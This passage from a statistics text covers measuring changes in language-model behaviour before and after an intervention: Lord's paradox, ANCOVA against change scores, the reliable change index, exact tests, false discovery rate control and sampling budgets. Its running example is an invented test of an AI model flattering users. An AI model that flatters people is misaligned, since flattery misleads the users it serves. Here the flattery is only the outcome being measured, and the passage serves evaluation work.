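So far the choice between the two methods has been about precision and chance imbalance, but without random assignment they can give contradictory answers however much data there is. The psychometrician Frederic Lord described the problem in a two-page paper in 1967, which *Lord's Paradox Revisited* (Pearl, 2016) quotes at length. A university weighs its students in September and again in June. Individual students have gained or lost weight, but the distribution of weights within each sex is unchanged. One statistician compares the average gains, which are zero for both sexes, and concludes that the sexes did not respond differently to the dining-hall food. Another runs an ANCOVA and finds that boys gained substantially more than girls who started at the same weight. Lord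 thought both were visibly correct. He concluded that no statistical procedure could be relied on to properly allow for pre-existing differences between groups.

Two calculations with the flattery test show how the conflict arises. In each, the intervention has no effect, the model gives ten answers per prompt, and the slope is 0.8. The treated prompts have an observed baseline of 40%, and the controls have one of 20%.

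Suppose first that the groups truly differ. A team adds a set of writing prompts, in which users ask about their own poems and stories. The true failure rates on these prompts average 40% (from a Beta(1, 1.5) distribution). The team trains the model on honest feedback about writing and uses the original prompts as controls. Since the training does nothing, the second round again gives 40% for the writing prompts and 20% for the controls, and the change-score effect is correctly zero. ANCOVA subtracts only 0.8 of the 20-point baseline gap, or 16 points. The remaining 4 points look like an increase in flattery caused by the training.

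The error arises because noisy scores tend to move back towards the average of their own set. If a writing prompt and an original prompt both have an observed baseline of 30%, the writing prompt probably scored below its true rate by chance and the original prompt probably scored above its own, so their expected later rates are 32% and 28%. ANCOVA compares prompts with equal baselines, so it finds a 4-point difference that the training did not cause.

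Suppose instead that all the prompts come from the original test. The team trains on a group it picked for high observed rates, which average 40%, and uses a group averaging 20% as controls. Some of those high rates are due to chance, and the treated group's true average is only 36%. If the training does nothing, the treated group averages 36% in the second round and the controls average 20%. Change scores show a false 4-point reduction in flattery. ANCOVA predicts a 16-point gap from the baseline scores, which matches the observed gap, so it correctly finds no effect.

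| | Writing prompts against original prompts | Original prompts picked by observed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Observed baseline, treated and control | 40% and 20% | 40% and 20% |
| True rates throughout | 40% and 20% | 36% and 20% |
| Effect according to change scores | 0 | −4 points |
| Effect according to ANCOVA | +4 points | 0 |

Sampling more generations per prompt would reduce both false effects, from about 14 points each with one generation to about 1 point each with forty. Adding more prompts would only make the estimates of these false effects more precise.

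These calculations match the general result in van Breukelen (2006), *ANCOVA versus change from baseline*. When researchers assign treatment according to the observed baseline, only ANCOVA is unbiased. When they compare existing groups that differ at baseline, ANCOVA and change scores cannot both be unbiased, and van Breukelen considers change scores the safer choice. In the paper's example, a study of depression prevention, the treatment appeared to work when analyzed with change scores but not with ANCOVA.

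Van Breukelen also recommends taking two baseline measurements, which is easy with a language model because the original checkpoint is still available. In the flattery test, a second baseline would distinguish the two situations. The gap between the writing prompts and the original prompts would still be about 20 points, but the gap between the groups picked for their scores would shrink to about 16.

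### What the two statisticians were estimating

Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, argues that both of Lord's statisticians were right because they answered different questions. A student's sex affects September weight, which in turn affects June weight, and sex may also affect June weight by other routes. The average gain captures the total effect of sex on weight gain. ANCOVA captures the direct effect, with September weight held fixed. In a linear model, the total effect on gain is zero when

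direct effect = baseline gap × (1 − slope)

With a gap of 20 and a slope of 0.8, the direct effect is 4, the same number as in the writing example.

Whether to adjust for the baseline depends on the causal structure. Pearl also considers a version in which students of different weights tend to choose different dining halls, and the question is whether the halls' diets affect weight. In this version, September weight influences both the choice of hall and June weight, so it is a confounder, and the statistician who adjusts for it is right.

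Pearl's account of the original puzzle does not justify using ANCOVA in the writing example. A student's weight in September influences the weight in June, but the number of failures in one set of ten answers has no influence on the number in the next ten. The observed failure rate is only a measurement of the true rate, which stays the same when the checkpoint is unchanged. The slope between true rates is therefore 1, which makes the direct effect zero. The 4 points come from noise in the baseline, not from any causal path.

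In *Lord's Paradox*, Shiffrin reads even the original example this way. He argues that a scientist looking at Lord's data would conclude that the students' weights were fluctuating without any general gain or loss. To him, Lord seemed to be showing that misusing ANCOVA leads to absurd conclusions.

Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2023), in *Lord's 'paradox' explained*, take almost the opposite view. They argue that the two methods can estimate the same causal effect but tend to err in opposite directions. In their simulation, boys weigh 12 kg more than girls in both rounds, and sex has a true effect of 6 kg on later weight among students with equal baselines. Change scores give an effect of 0. ANCOVA gives the correct 6.0 kg if the baseline is free of noise, 7.8 kg with one noisy baseline, and 7.0 kg with the average of two. With one noisy baseline, the estimated slope falls from 0.50 to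 0.35, so the regression subtracts 4.2 kg from the 12 kg difference instead of 6 kg.

The simulation shows that change scores can hide a real effect, but this result depends on Tennant and colleagues' assumption that half of the initial weight gap would have disappeared by June if sex had no further influence. Change scores are right only if the gap would have stayed the same without the treatment, an assumption known as parallel trends. Senn doubts that this ever holds for patients in a study that can support causal conclusions, since blood pressure, for example, rises faster with age in some people than in others. He concludes that when groups differ at baseline, ANCOVA will often be biased and change scores almost certainly will be.

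ANCOVA was right for the prompts picked by their observed baseline, even though nothing there was random. Lydersen and Skovlund (2021), in *Do not adjust for the baseline value in observational studies*, recommend adjusting only in randomised trials, partly because participants in observational studies may already have been exposed before the baseline measurement. This is too simple as a general rule, since it would give the wrong answer for those prompts.

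### Correcting for a noisy baseline

Correcting the ANCOVA slope for noise removes the false effect for the writing prompts, but it would create one for the groups picked for their scores. With ten generations per prompt, the reliability is 0.8, and dividing the slope, also 0.8, by the reliability gives 1. A slope of 1 makes ANCOVA equivalent to comparing change scores.

*ANCOVA Versus CHANGE From Baseline in Nonrandomized Studies* (van Breukelen, 2013) shows more generally that correcting for baseline noise leads back to either ANCOVA or change scores, depending on whether the researcher assumes a true difference between the groups. In effect, the correction replaces each noisy score with a better estimate of the true rate by pulling it towards an average. If each score is pulled towards its own group's average, the writing prompts stay at 40% and the originals at 20%. If all scores are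 pulled towards the overall average of 20%, the high-scoring group's 40% becomes 36%. Choosing between these averages requires knowing how the groups were formed.

The popular compromise of using the change score as the outcome and including the baseline in the regression doesn't help either. Subtracting "before" from both sides of the ANCOVA equation lowers the slope by 1 but leaves the estimated effect *c* unchanged. Simulations in *Analysis of covariance (ANCOVA) with difference scores* confirm that measurement error biases both versions identically.

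### When a language-model evaluation needs ANCOVA

Language models offer a way around Lord's paradox that medicine lacks, because researchers can copy a checkpoint. They can give one copy the intervention and another sham fine-tuning, then test both on the same prompts. The difference between the change scores is

(intervention − baseline) − (sham − baseline) = intervention − sham

When both groups share a baseline, the gap between them at baseline is zero and the baseline cancels out of the comparison, whatever its value and however noisy it is. The choice of *k* then makes no difference, and ANCOVA adds little. Kaplan's comparison of Qwen models trained on harmful medical answers with those trained on correct ones has a shared baseline, so the 12-point difference does not depend on it.

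The baseline cancels only if both treatments share a single baseline measurement. Suppose a team runs the flattery test separately before each kind of training, with one generation per prompt, and subtracts each result from the score after that training. Both baselines measure the same checkpoint, so any difference between them is noise. If neither kind of training has an effect, subtracting the separate baselines widens the 95% margin from 4.7 to 6.6 points. The team should pool the two baselines to describe the starting point and leave them out of the comparison between treatments.

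ANCOVA is useful when different base models receive different treatments. A study might randomly assign ten of 20 base models to the intervention and the other ten to sham fine-tuning. Each model would supply one row of data, with its average failure rates before and after treatment. Some models flatter far more than others to begin with, so the two groups' baselines could differ substantially by chance, and adjusting for the baseline would correct for that difference.

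How best to use the baseline in such a study depends on how closely the models keep their original ranking after training. If the models that flattered most still flatter most afterwards, *r* is high and change scores do about as well as ANCOVA. If the intervention brings every model to a similar level, *r* may be close to zero in the treated group, and subtracting the baselines would add the original differences as noise. ANCOVA adapts to either situation by estimating the slope from the data, though with 20 models the estimate will be rough. More prompts or generations per model would make each average more precise but would not add rows to the regression.

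Comparisons between behaviours are harder. A team may train a model to stop flattering and use the model's rate of unnecessary refusals as a control for the general effects of fine-tuning. The two behaviours truly differ at baseline, so ANCOVA with noisy scores risks the same error as in the writing example. Change scores avoid that error but assume parallel trends, meaning that both rates would have changed by the same number of points without the intervention. This assumption may also be false. If any fine-tuning tends to cut failure rates by a quarter, a 40% rate will fall by 10 points and a 20% rate by 5, and the extra 5 points will look like an effect of the intervention. Testing both behaviours after a sham run would measure these side effects directly.

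Overlap between the groups' baselines also matters. If one prompt set has baselines from 0 to 30% and another from 60 to 100%, the ANCOVA estimate depends entirely on extending two straight lines across the gap from 30 to 60%, where neither set has prompts. Tennant and colleagues generally advise restricting such comparisons to the range where the groups overlap.

Some evaluations assign treatment by baseline score, for example by training only on prompts that failed at least four times out of ten. Senn points out that ANCOVA can handle this design if the relationship between before and after is linear and the effect is constant. The assignment rule must depend only on the observed score. If the team also drops prompts that look unfair, or adds some from a topic it considers dangerous, the groups may differ in ways that the baseline does not capture.

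### A model for repeated passes and failures

Ordinary ANCOVA treats an observed failure rate as a plain number with the same amount of noise everywhere, although the noise depends on the true rate and the number of generations. A logistic mixed model uses the individual passes and failures instead. It works with the log-odds of failure, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which can take any value while *p* stays between 0 and 1. For a randomised comparison between treated and control prompts, a simple version is:

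log-odds of failure = *m* + *u* + *g* × after + *h* × after × treated

Each generation is one row of data. The constant *m* sets the general level, and *u* is each prompt's own tendency to fail, treated as a random draw from a bell curve. The term *g* is the change that both groups share, and *h* is the extra change in the treated group, which is the effect of interest. The model is called "mixed" because it combines fixed quantities such as *h* with random ones such as *u*.

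This equation has no term for a difference between the groups at baseline. Van Breukelen proved that for ordinary numerical scores, a repeated-measures model without that term is equivalent to ANCOVA. Adding a term for "treated" allows the groups to start at different levels and makes the analysis resemble a comparison of change scores. The choice between analyses in Lord's paradox therefore becomes a choice about whether to include this term. Random assignment justifies leaving it out. Kurz (2022) prefers this multilevel form of ANCOVA for randomised before-and-after data in *Just use multilevel models for your pre/post RCT data*.

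The model accounts for noise in the baseline automatically. It estimates each prompt's tendency from all of that prompt's answers and pulls the estimate towards the average, more strongly when there are few answers. It can also handle prompts with unequal numbers of answers. However, if the intervention affects some prompts more than others, the model needs another random term for the intervention's effect on each prompt. Without that term, extra answers per prompt can make the margin of error for a wider pool of prompts far too narrow. Studies with several training runs also need a random term for the run.

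The model also assumes that *u* follows a bell curve. The flattery test violates this assumption because some of its prompts almost never fail, which gives the true rates a long tail on the log-odds scale. A team can check how much this matters by simulating data from a plausible spread of rates and fitting the model to it.

Researchers need to convert results on the log-odds scale before comparing them with a change in the average failure rate. Suppose the estimate of *h* means that the intervention multiplies the odds of failure by 0.7. A prompt that fails half the time would then fail 41% of the time, a fall of about 9 percentage points, while one that fails 2% of the time would improve by only 0.6 points. To get the effect on the average, researchers should use the fitted model to predict every prompt's failure rate with and without the intervention, then average the differences.

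## Testing each prompt's change with the reliable change index

Neither a comparison of averages nor ANCOVA shows which prompts an intervention changed. Psychotherapists had the same problem with their patients, and in the 1980s the psychologist Neil Jacobson and his colleagues proposed the reliable change index, which tests each patient separately. It is now a standard tool in clinical research. In 2026 a researcher applied it to language models, testing individual exam questions instead of patients.

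### A verdict on each patient

Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, criticised group comparisons because an average doesn't show how much patients differ in their response, and because a clear difference between groups can still be trivial. In their example, patients treated for obesity lose two pounds on average while the control group loses nothing. If patients vary little, the standardised effect is large, even though nobody is noticeably thinner. Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, adds that even when a treatment works on average, the group means can't show what happened to any one person who received it.

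Jacobson and Truax therefore wanted to sort patients into those who had improved, those who had got worse and those whose scores had moved no more than an imprecise questionnaire would move by itself. The calculation has three steps:

standard error of measurement = *s* × √(1 − reliability)

standard error of the difference = √(2 × standard error of measurement²)

reliable change index (RCI) = (later score − baseline) / standard error of the difference

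Here *s* is the standard deviation of the patients' scores before treatment. The first line estimates the noise in one score, and the second accounts for the noise in both scores. If a patient hasn't changed and the noise follows a bell curve, the index will fall outside the range −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time.

In their worked example, a patient goes from 32.5 to 47.5 on a scale where higher is better. The standard deviation is 7.5 and the reliability is 0.80, so the standard error of measurement is 3.35 and the standard error of the difference is 4.74. The index is 15 / 4.74 = 3.16, so the patient has reliably improved. Any change of more than 9.3 points would have counted as reliable.

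To count a patient as recovered, Jacobson and Truax also required the score to pass a cutoff. They preferred one halfway between the averages of the troubled and healthy populations, which here is 50, and this patient did not reach it. When they applied both criteria to 30 couples in marital therapy, 33% had recovered, 30% had improved without recovering, and 37% had done neither. An alignment team could use the same two criteria, because a prompt's failure rate can drop a great deal, for example from 90% to 50%, and still be high.

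### Arguments about the error term

The numerator of the index is simple subtraction, so nearly all the later debate has been about the denominator. According to the web page *Reliable change criterion calculator*, the first version, from 1984, left out the square root of two, and other researchers added it in 1986. Without that factor, the index would flag about 17% of unchanged patients instead of 5%.

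The formula also assumes that scores are equally noisy before and after treatment. Maassen (2004), in *The standard error in the Jacobson and Truax Reliable Change Index*, compared three versions of the standard error and preferred one that drops this assumption:

standard error of the difference = √(standard error before² + standard error after²)

This suits alignment work, because an intervention that succeeds moves failure rates towards zero, where there is less noise.

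A rival approach measures how much scores differ between two tests of people who shouldn't have changed. Maassen objected that this counts practice effects twice. In reply, *Standard error in the Jacobson and Truax Reliable Change Index* argued that the classical formula gives poor estimates. Practice effects are a problem with patients, who may do better on a memory test because they have taken it before. A checkpoint keeps no memory of earlier generations, so a team can avoid the problem by comparing two runs of the same model, as Kaplan did.

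More seriously, the index uses one error band for everybody. *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index* (Chalmers and Campbell, 2025) reviews and repeats simulations in which this band was too strict for people near the ends of the scale and too lenient for some in the middle. It also examines an alternative based on item response theory, which models how a person's underlying trait affects each answer and gives each person a separate standard error.

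Their method also uses the group's average change to estimate each patient's change. If patients improved on average, it assumes that any given patient probably improved too, and shifts each estimate in that direction. In their simulations, this raised the chance of detecting a real change, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points on a five-item test, without pushing the false alarm rate above its target. The drawback is that a patient who got worse while the others got better may look unchanged. This matters especially to safety researchers, because a prompt that draws *more* flattery after an anti-flattery intervention is one of the things they most want to find.

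In *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index*, McAleavey (2021) criticizes the whole method more harshly and argues that the index is the best available tool in only a few situations, that people often miscalculate it, and that it misses too many real changes.

### Two thousand exam questions, ten answers each

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the index to language models. It compared successive versions of the same models on an exam, so it is about capability, and neither update was an alignment intervention. But it tested which items changed by more than noise, and an alignment team would want to know the same about its prompts.

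Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 (both with 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) with Qwen 3 (8 billion) on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The questions had up to ten options each, and 500 came from each of physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7, for 80,000 answers in all. A question's score was the share of its ten answers that were right. Cacioli used the version of the standard error that allows the noise to differ between the two rounds.

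| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Reliability of item scores, old and new version | 0.973 and 0.966 | 0.988 and 0.996 |
| Smallest change that counts as reliable | 16.7 points | 10.7 points |
| Items excluded as all right or all wrong in both versions | 1,048 (52%) | 1,348 (67%) |
| Items flagged as improved | 321 or 220 | 306 |
| Items flagged as worse | 270 or 206 | 254 |

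The Qwen update raised accuracy by less than 3 points, yet 28% of the 2,000 items changed reliably, some improving and others getting worse. For half of these 560 items, the number of correct answers out of ten changed by at least nine. Even on an unchanged item with a true accuracy of 50%, where noise is greatest, sampling noise would produce a change that large only about once in 25,000 comparisons. The average gain was small because losses on some items offset most of the gains on others.

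The Llama counts are less clear because the paper gives two totals for the flagged items, 591 and 426. Only 426 fits the breakdown by baseline accuracy. That breakdown has 268 changed items with low or high baselines, so a total of 591 would need another 323 from the middle, which has only 311 items. Most likely, 591 counts items that moved by two or more answers out of ten, and 426 counts those that moved by three or more. Calculating the standard error from only the 952 items left after the exclusions would produce this difference by raising the Llama threshold from 16.7 to about 24 points. It would not change the Qwen count, because the threshold there would still lie between one answer and two.

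The exclusions greatly increase the share of changed items, from 28% to 86% for Qwen. But an item that both versions of a model get wrong in all ten attempts is a clear example of an unchanged item, so leaving such items out inflates the share that changed. The 28% is the better summary of how the update affected performance on the benchmark.

The exclusions also affect how change varies with baseline accuracy. Among Qwen items that started at 0 to 20% accuracy, 83% changed reliably, all for the better. Among those that started at 80 to 100%, 81% changed reliably, nearly all for the worse. Some of this is automatic. Cacioli had removed every item that stayed at zero, so any remaining item that started at zero must have risen, and an item that starts at 10% cannot fall by two answers. Regression to the mean also contributes.

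Cacioli concedes much of this, but replies that regression can't explain the results by subject. Llama 3.1 improved in three subjects and got worse in physics, where about two items improved for every three that declined. Qwen 3 improved in three and got worse in law. This is a reasonable argument for real differences between subjects, but Cacioli could make it more simply with a paired comparison of average accuracy within each subject, without judging whether individual items changed.

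The study also checked the usual shortcut of asking each question once at temperature 0. For Llama, greedy answers changed on 329 items, and the index classified 83 of those as unchanged. Those 83 are 25% of the items that greedy scoring flagged, but only about 5% of the items that the index classified as unchanged. The abstract mistakenly describes the 25% as a share of unchanged items. Of the 425 items that the index flagged, 179 (42%) showed no change in the greedy answers. Not all these disagreements are errors by greedy scoring, since it measures the model at a different temperature and the index itself makes mistakes.

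### What one threshold does to an unchanged item

With ten answers per item, scores move in steps of 10 points, so thresholds of 16.7 and 10.7 points both flag any item that moves by two or more answers. This rule suits some items better than others, because noise is largest at a true rate of 50% but the index uses one average noise level for the whole test. Most of the MMLU-Pro items are at or near 0 or 100%, where there is hardly any noise, so the average is tiny and the threshold is far too low for the items in between.

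The table gives the chance of flagging an item that hasn't changed. The three-answer rule comes from applying the index to the invented flattery test with ten generations per prompt, where the reliability is 0.80 and the threshold is 29.6 points.

| True rate in both rounds | Standard deviation of the change from noise alone | Flagged by the two-answer rule | Flagged by the three-answer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
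| 2% | 6 points | 3% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 10 points | 11% | 1% |
| 10% | 13 points | 24% | 6% |
| 20% | 18 points | 39% | 16% |
| 50% | 22 points | 50% | 26% |

So when an item has a true rate of 50% and hasn't changed, Cacioli's rule still flags it about half the time, ten times the nominal 5%. In the flattery test, an unchanged checkpoint would produce about 42 "reliable" changes among the 400 prompts, instead of the 20 expected at the nominal rate.

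With one generation per prompt, the index filters out nothing. The threshold in the flattery test is then 94 points, and a single pass/fail label can only move by 0 or 100, so all of the 91 or so labels that flip by chance count as reliable changes. Cacioli recommends at least three samples per item as a low-compute alternative to one, on the grounds that three already give a reliability of about 0.90. But with three samples, the Llama threshold would be about 30 points and each answer would be worth 33, so a difference of one answer would count as reliable. An item that stayed at 50% would be counted as changed 69% of the time. A benchmark full of items at 0% and 100% has high reliability because it separates easy items from hard ones very well, but that doesn't guarantee that it can detect change in the items between them.

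Whether one prompt's change counts as reliable therefore depends on which other prompts are in the test. Adding a thousand prompts that never produce flattery would lower the average noise, which would lower the threshold for all the other prompts.

Cacioli acknowledges that the single error band is a simplification but argues that the main analysis was cautious, because a planned check with separate errors for items of different difficulty found more reliable change. That doesn't follow, since standard errors that are too small would also increase the number of changes flagged. With ten answers per round and a true rate of 50%, the threshold must be about 44 percentage points, and any method that flags smaller changes at that rate will produce more than 5% false alarms. Near 0%, a smaller error band could lower the threshold to a single answer, which an unchanged item with a true rate of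 2% would reach about 30% of the time.

We can roughly estimate how many of the flagged Llama items were false alarms by assuming that the true rates follow a Beta distribution with the mean and reliability that Cacioli reports for Llama 3. Comparing that model with itself would then flag about 11% of the 2,000 items under the two-answer rule and about 5% under the three-answer rule, whereas Cacioli found 30% and 21%. Most of the flagged changes were therefore probably real, even for Llama, but a reader has little reason to trust any single flagged item from the middle of the range.

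### What the permutation test compared

Cacioli checked the index against chance by shuffling the version labels 1,000 times and counting the items flagged as improved each time. For Llama, the 95th percentile of these counts was 229. If the index worked as intended, noise would produce about 24 false improvements among the 952 items (2.5%), so 229 looks like proof that the index fails badly.

However, the shuffling probably kept each item's ten answers together and swapped only the labels "old" and "new". An item that rose by 40 points then becomes one that fell by 40 points. The size of the change stays the same, so the number of flagged items never varies, and only the split between improved and worse does. Tossing a fair coin for each flagged item gives a 95th percentile of about 230 heads for 426 items and 299 for 560, close to the paper's figures of 229 for Llama and 299 for Qwen.

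On this reading, the check works like McNemar's test. It can show that improvements outnumber losses, but not that more items were flagged than noise would produce. Qwen's 306 improvements narrowly exceed the chance level, and its 254 losses don't. For Llama, the paper reports that improvements (321) and losses (270) both exceed the chance level, which is impossible when the total is fixed. The error seems to come from comparing counts that add up to 591 with a chance level based on 426. The matching counts are 220 and 206, and neither exceeds the chance level of 229.

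A better control would run the old version a second time, collecting another 20,000 answers per model, and apply the index to the two runs. Because both runs use the same version, every item the index flagged would be a false alarm. Counting these would measure the false alarm rate without assuming anything about the distribution of the noise.

### Exact tests for single prompts

For pass/fail generations, Fisher's exact test can be used without estimating an error band from the other prompts. Given the total number of failures on a prompt, it calculates how often randomly dividing the generations into two rounds would split the failures at least as unevenly as the real division did. If a prompt fails 5 times out of 10 before an intervention and 0 out of 10 after it, p = 0.033, because 5 failures placed at random among the 20 generations would all land in the same round 3.3% of the time.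 For a prompt that goes from 4 failures to 0, p = 0.087.

This test requires a change of much more than two answers. A prompt has to drop from 5 failures to 0, for example, or from 8 to 2. The test is stricter than it needs to be, because with ten generations only a few, widely spaced p-values are possible. Among the 400 flattery prompts, an unchanged checkpoint would produce about 2 false alarms at the 5% level, compared with 42 for the index.

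The drawback of Fisher's test is that it misses more real changes. If an intervention cuts a prompt's true failure rate from 50% to 10%, Fisher's test has about a 30% chance of detecting the change with ten generations per round, compared with 79% for the three-answer rule. With 40 generations per round, Fisher's test would detect it more than 95% of the time. The index is also insensitive when failures are rarer, which supports McAleavey's complaint. When a prompt's failure rate drops from 20% to zero, the three-answer rule detects the change only about a third of the time with ten generations per round.

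### Four hundred verdicts at once

Even a perfectly calibrated test at the 5% threshold will flag 5% of unchanged prompts as changed, so a team that tests 400 unchanged prompts should expect 20 false verdicts. The bluntest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 400 = 0.000125. With ten generations per round, a prompt would then count as improved only if its failures fell from 9 or 10 to 0, or from 10 to 1.

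Most researchers who run many tests choose a milder goal. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among the results that a team reports as real. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest and finding the last one that is no greater than

rank × target rate / number of tests

Everything up to that rank counts as a discovery. Mytsyk and colleagues used this method in their sycophancy study, where 26 training runs led to 166 tests across models, benchmarks and settings. At a target rate of 5%, 77 of the 166 tests counted as discoveries. The 77th p-value was 0.0228, below the cutoff for that rank of 77 × 0.05 / 166 = 0.0232.

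In the flattery test, whether a prompt's change counts as significant under the procedure depends on how many other prompts changed. If six prompts each fell from 8 failures to 0 (p = 0.0007), all six would pass. Prompts that fell from 5 to 0 would pass only if about 260 of the 400 p-values were as small as theirs or smaller. Ten generations are therefore too few to detect modest changes in a few prompts, whichever correction is used.

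*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, shows how much this matters in practice for a looser version of the problem. It studied automated systems that search a model for patterns of behaviour, such as a tendency to draw orange cats when asked for cats in kitchens. Without a correction, between 40% and 95% of the patterns these systems reported were false. A variant of Benjamini–Hochberg that remains valid however the tests are related brought the rate down to about the 10% target, but lost an average of 36% of the true discoveries for the same number of queries. The paper's own method, DISCO, recovers some of those discoveries because it doesn't require researchers to fix the number of hypotheses in advance.

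Their procedure uses half the queries to find candidates and the other half to test them with fresh outputs, an approach that would suit per-prompt tests very well. A team could screen all 400 prompts with ten generations per round, choose the 40 that seem to have changed most, and draw 40 new generations for each of them from both checkpoints. The correction then has to cover 40 tests instead of 400, and any luck that helped a prompt get selected doesn't carry over into the new data.

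Some prompts also need fewer generations than others. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes rules that stop sampling answers to a prompt early if they are consistent, which leaves more generations for prompts where the answers vary.

### Borrowing strength from the other prompts

Fisher's test looks at each prompt as if the rest of the test did not exist. The index goes to the other extreme and gives every prompt the same noise. Cacioli names the obvious middle course, a beta-binomial model, which keeps the correct noise for each prompt and still uses the others as a guide to what is plausible. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out such a model for success rates. In terms of failures it becomes:

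failures on a prompt ~ Binomial(*K*, *p*), where *p* ~ Beta(*a*, *b*)

In a real test, researchers would estimate *a* and *b* from the data. After *x* failures in *K* generations, the best estimate of a prompt's true rate is (*a* + *x*)/(*a* + *b* + *K*). In the flattery test, where *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 2, the estimate is 44% for a prompt with 5 failures in 10 generations and 4% for a prompt with none.

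To turn this into a verdict on change, the model also needs an assumption about how common change is. Suppose that an intervention leaves nine prompts in ten exactly as they were and gives the tenth a new true rate, drawn from the same Beta distribution. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular prompt is one of those that changed. The three-answer rule would flag all three of these prompts:

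| Failures out of 10, before and after | p-value from Fisher's test | Probability that the true rate changed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 0.033 | 72% |
| 3 and 0 | 0.21 | 32% |
| 7 and 4 | 0.37 | 6% |

The last two prompts both moved by three answers, but their results under the model are very different because 7 and 4 are both ordinary results for a prompt that fails about half the time. The first row has a p-value of 0.033, but more than a quarter of prompts with such a result would not have changed, so the p-value should not be read as 97% confidence that the prompt changed.

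These probabilities depend on the assumed share of changed prompts. If half the prompts had changed, the 72% would become 96%. Estimating the share from all the prompts together is more defensible than guessing it, but with 400 prompts and ten generations each, the estimate will be rather uncertain.

The statistical model could also estimate from the data that most of the changes were improvements, as in Chalmers and Campbell's method. It would then take stronger evidence to classify a prompt's results as worse. For individuals who seem to differ from the rest, Chalmers and Campbell suggest calculating a second estimate without the group information. With a language model, it is easier to sample that prompt again to check whether its results got worse.

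## Repeating the measurements and the training

Researchers can sample again at every stage of an evaluation, and some would put their effort there instead of into statistical adjustment. ANCOVA gives the right answer only if the team knows how its groups were formed, and the beta-binomial model needs an estimate of how many prompts changed. Extra data can make such assumptions unnecessary. Researchers can ask a checkpoint the same question a thousand times or train many copies of it from the same starting point, an option doctors rarely have.

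Each kind of repetition reduces only some of the errors, so a team first needs to know which error is largest.

### The parts of the margin of error

Take one prompt's change score after one training run. It is the sum of five things: the method's average effect, the amount by which this prompt responds more or less than average, the amount by which this run turned out better or worse than average, the noise in the later score and (with a minus sign) the noise in the baseline. If these are independent, their variances add, and averaging over *n* independent draws divides a variance by *n*. A study with one shared baseline has *N* prompts, *R* training runs, *N* × *K* baseline generations and *N* × *K* × *R* later ones. Therefore:

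variance of *D* = prompt variance/*N* + run variance/*R* + noise before/(*N* × *K*) + noise after/(*N* × *K* × *R*)

As before, *D* is the average change score, and "noise" is the variance of a single generation, *p*(1 − *p*), averaged over prompts. The prompt variance measures how much the true change differs between prompts, and the run variance measures how much the true average change differs between training runs. A complete formula would add a term for differences between runs in which prompts they affect, but that term is divided by *N* × *R*, so it is usually small.

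The run variance is not divided by *N* or *K*, so increasing either one does not reduce it. If the method has no effect on average in the flattery test with ten generations per prompt, generation noise contributes 2 × 0.1143/4,000 = 0.000057 to the variance, which gives a 95% margin of 1.5 points. If the average failure rate also varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, that adds 0.0004 to the variance, seven times as much as generation noise, and the margin grows to 4.2 points. Averaging over five training runs reduces the margin to 2.1 points.

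| Training runs | Generations per prompt after each run | Later generations in total | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4,000 | 4.2 points |
| 1 | 100 | 40,000 | 4.1 points |
| 5 | 2 | 4,000 | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 10 | 20,000 | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 10 | 40,000 | 1.7 points |

All the rows use ten baseline generations per prompt. With a single training run, no number of generations can bring the margin below 3.9 points. The 1.5-point margin is correct for a claim about the one checkpoint the team trained and tested, but not for a claim about the method.

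### More generations or more prompts

For a fixed total number of generations, *N* × *K*, the noise terms stay the same however the team splits that total between *N* and *K*. Only the first term changes, and it shrinks as *N* grows. If new prompts are freely available, a team that cares about the average should therefore use as many prompts as possible, with one generation each.

Suppose the true changes in the flattery test vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points. For one checkpoint, 400 prompts with ten generations each give a margin of 1.8 points. Doubling the number of prompts cuts it to 1.3, while doubling the generations per prompt cuts it to 1.4. Even unlimited generations on the same 400 prompts would leave a margin of 1.0. If the intervention affects every prompt equally, doubling either number reduces the margin by the same amount.

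Good prompts do cost money, because someone has to write and check them. Minimising the variance for a fixed budget gives:

best *K* = √( (noise / prompt variance) × (cost of a prompt / cost of a generation) )

With a noise of 0.1143 and a prompt variance of 0.01, the best *K* is about 3 if a new prompt costs as much as one judged generation, 11 if it costs as much as ten, and 34 if it costs as much as a hundred.

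Published advice on repeating questions looks contradictory because the studies measured different things. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated single scores, where variation in question difficulty counts in full. With a fixed budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of adding new questions first and new wordings later. Wang compared two models on the same questions, where most of that variation cancels. Wang found that generation noise usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions, and recommends averaging over many answers. A before-and-after evaluation resembles Wang's case, so more generations help a great deal, although spreading the same number over new prompts would help at least as much.

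These formulas require an estimate of the prompt variance. The variance of the observed change scores overestimates it because it includes noise, so a team should subtract (noise before + noise after)/*K*. Wang tested the equivalent correction on 500 mathematics problems, with five answers to each. Without it, the estimates were typically off by about 70%, and adding questions did not help. The correction requires at least two generations per prompt, which is a reason not to use only one.

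For a claim about a single prompt, the margin for the change does not depend on *N* and is 1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*). At a true rate of 50%, ten generations per round give a margin of 44 points, and reducing it to 10 points takes about 190. At a true rate of 20%, a 10-point margin takes about 120. A team that wants to discuss ten particular prompts could sample each of them 190 times both before and after the intervention, using about as many generations as one full round of the flattery test.

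### Several wordings

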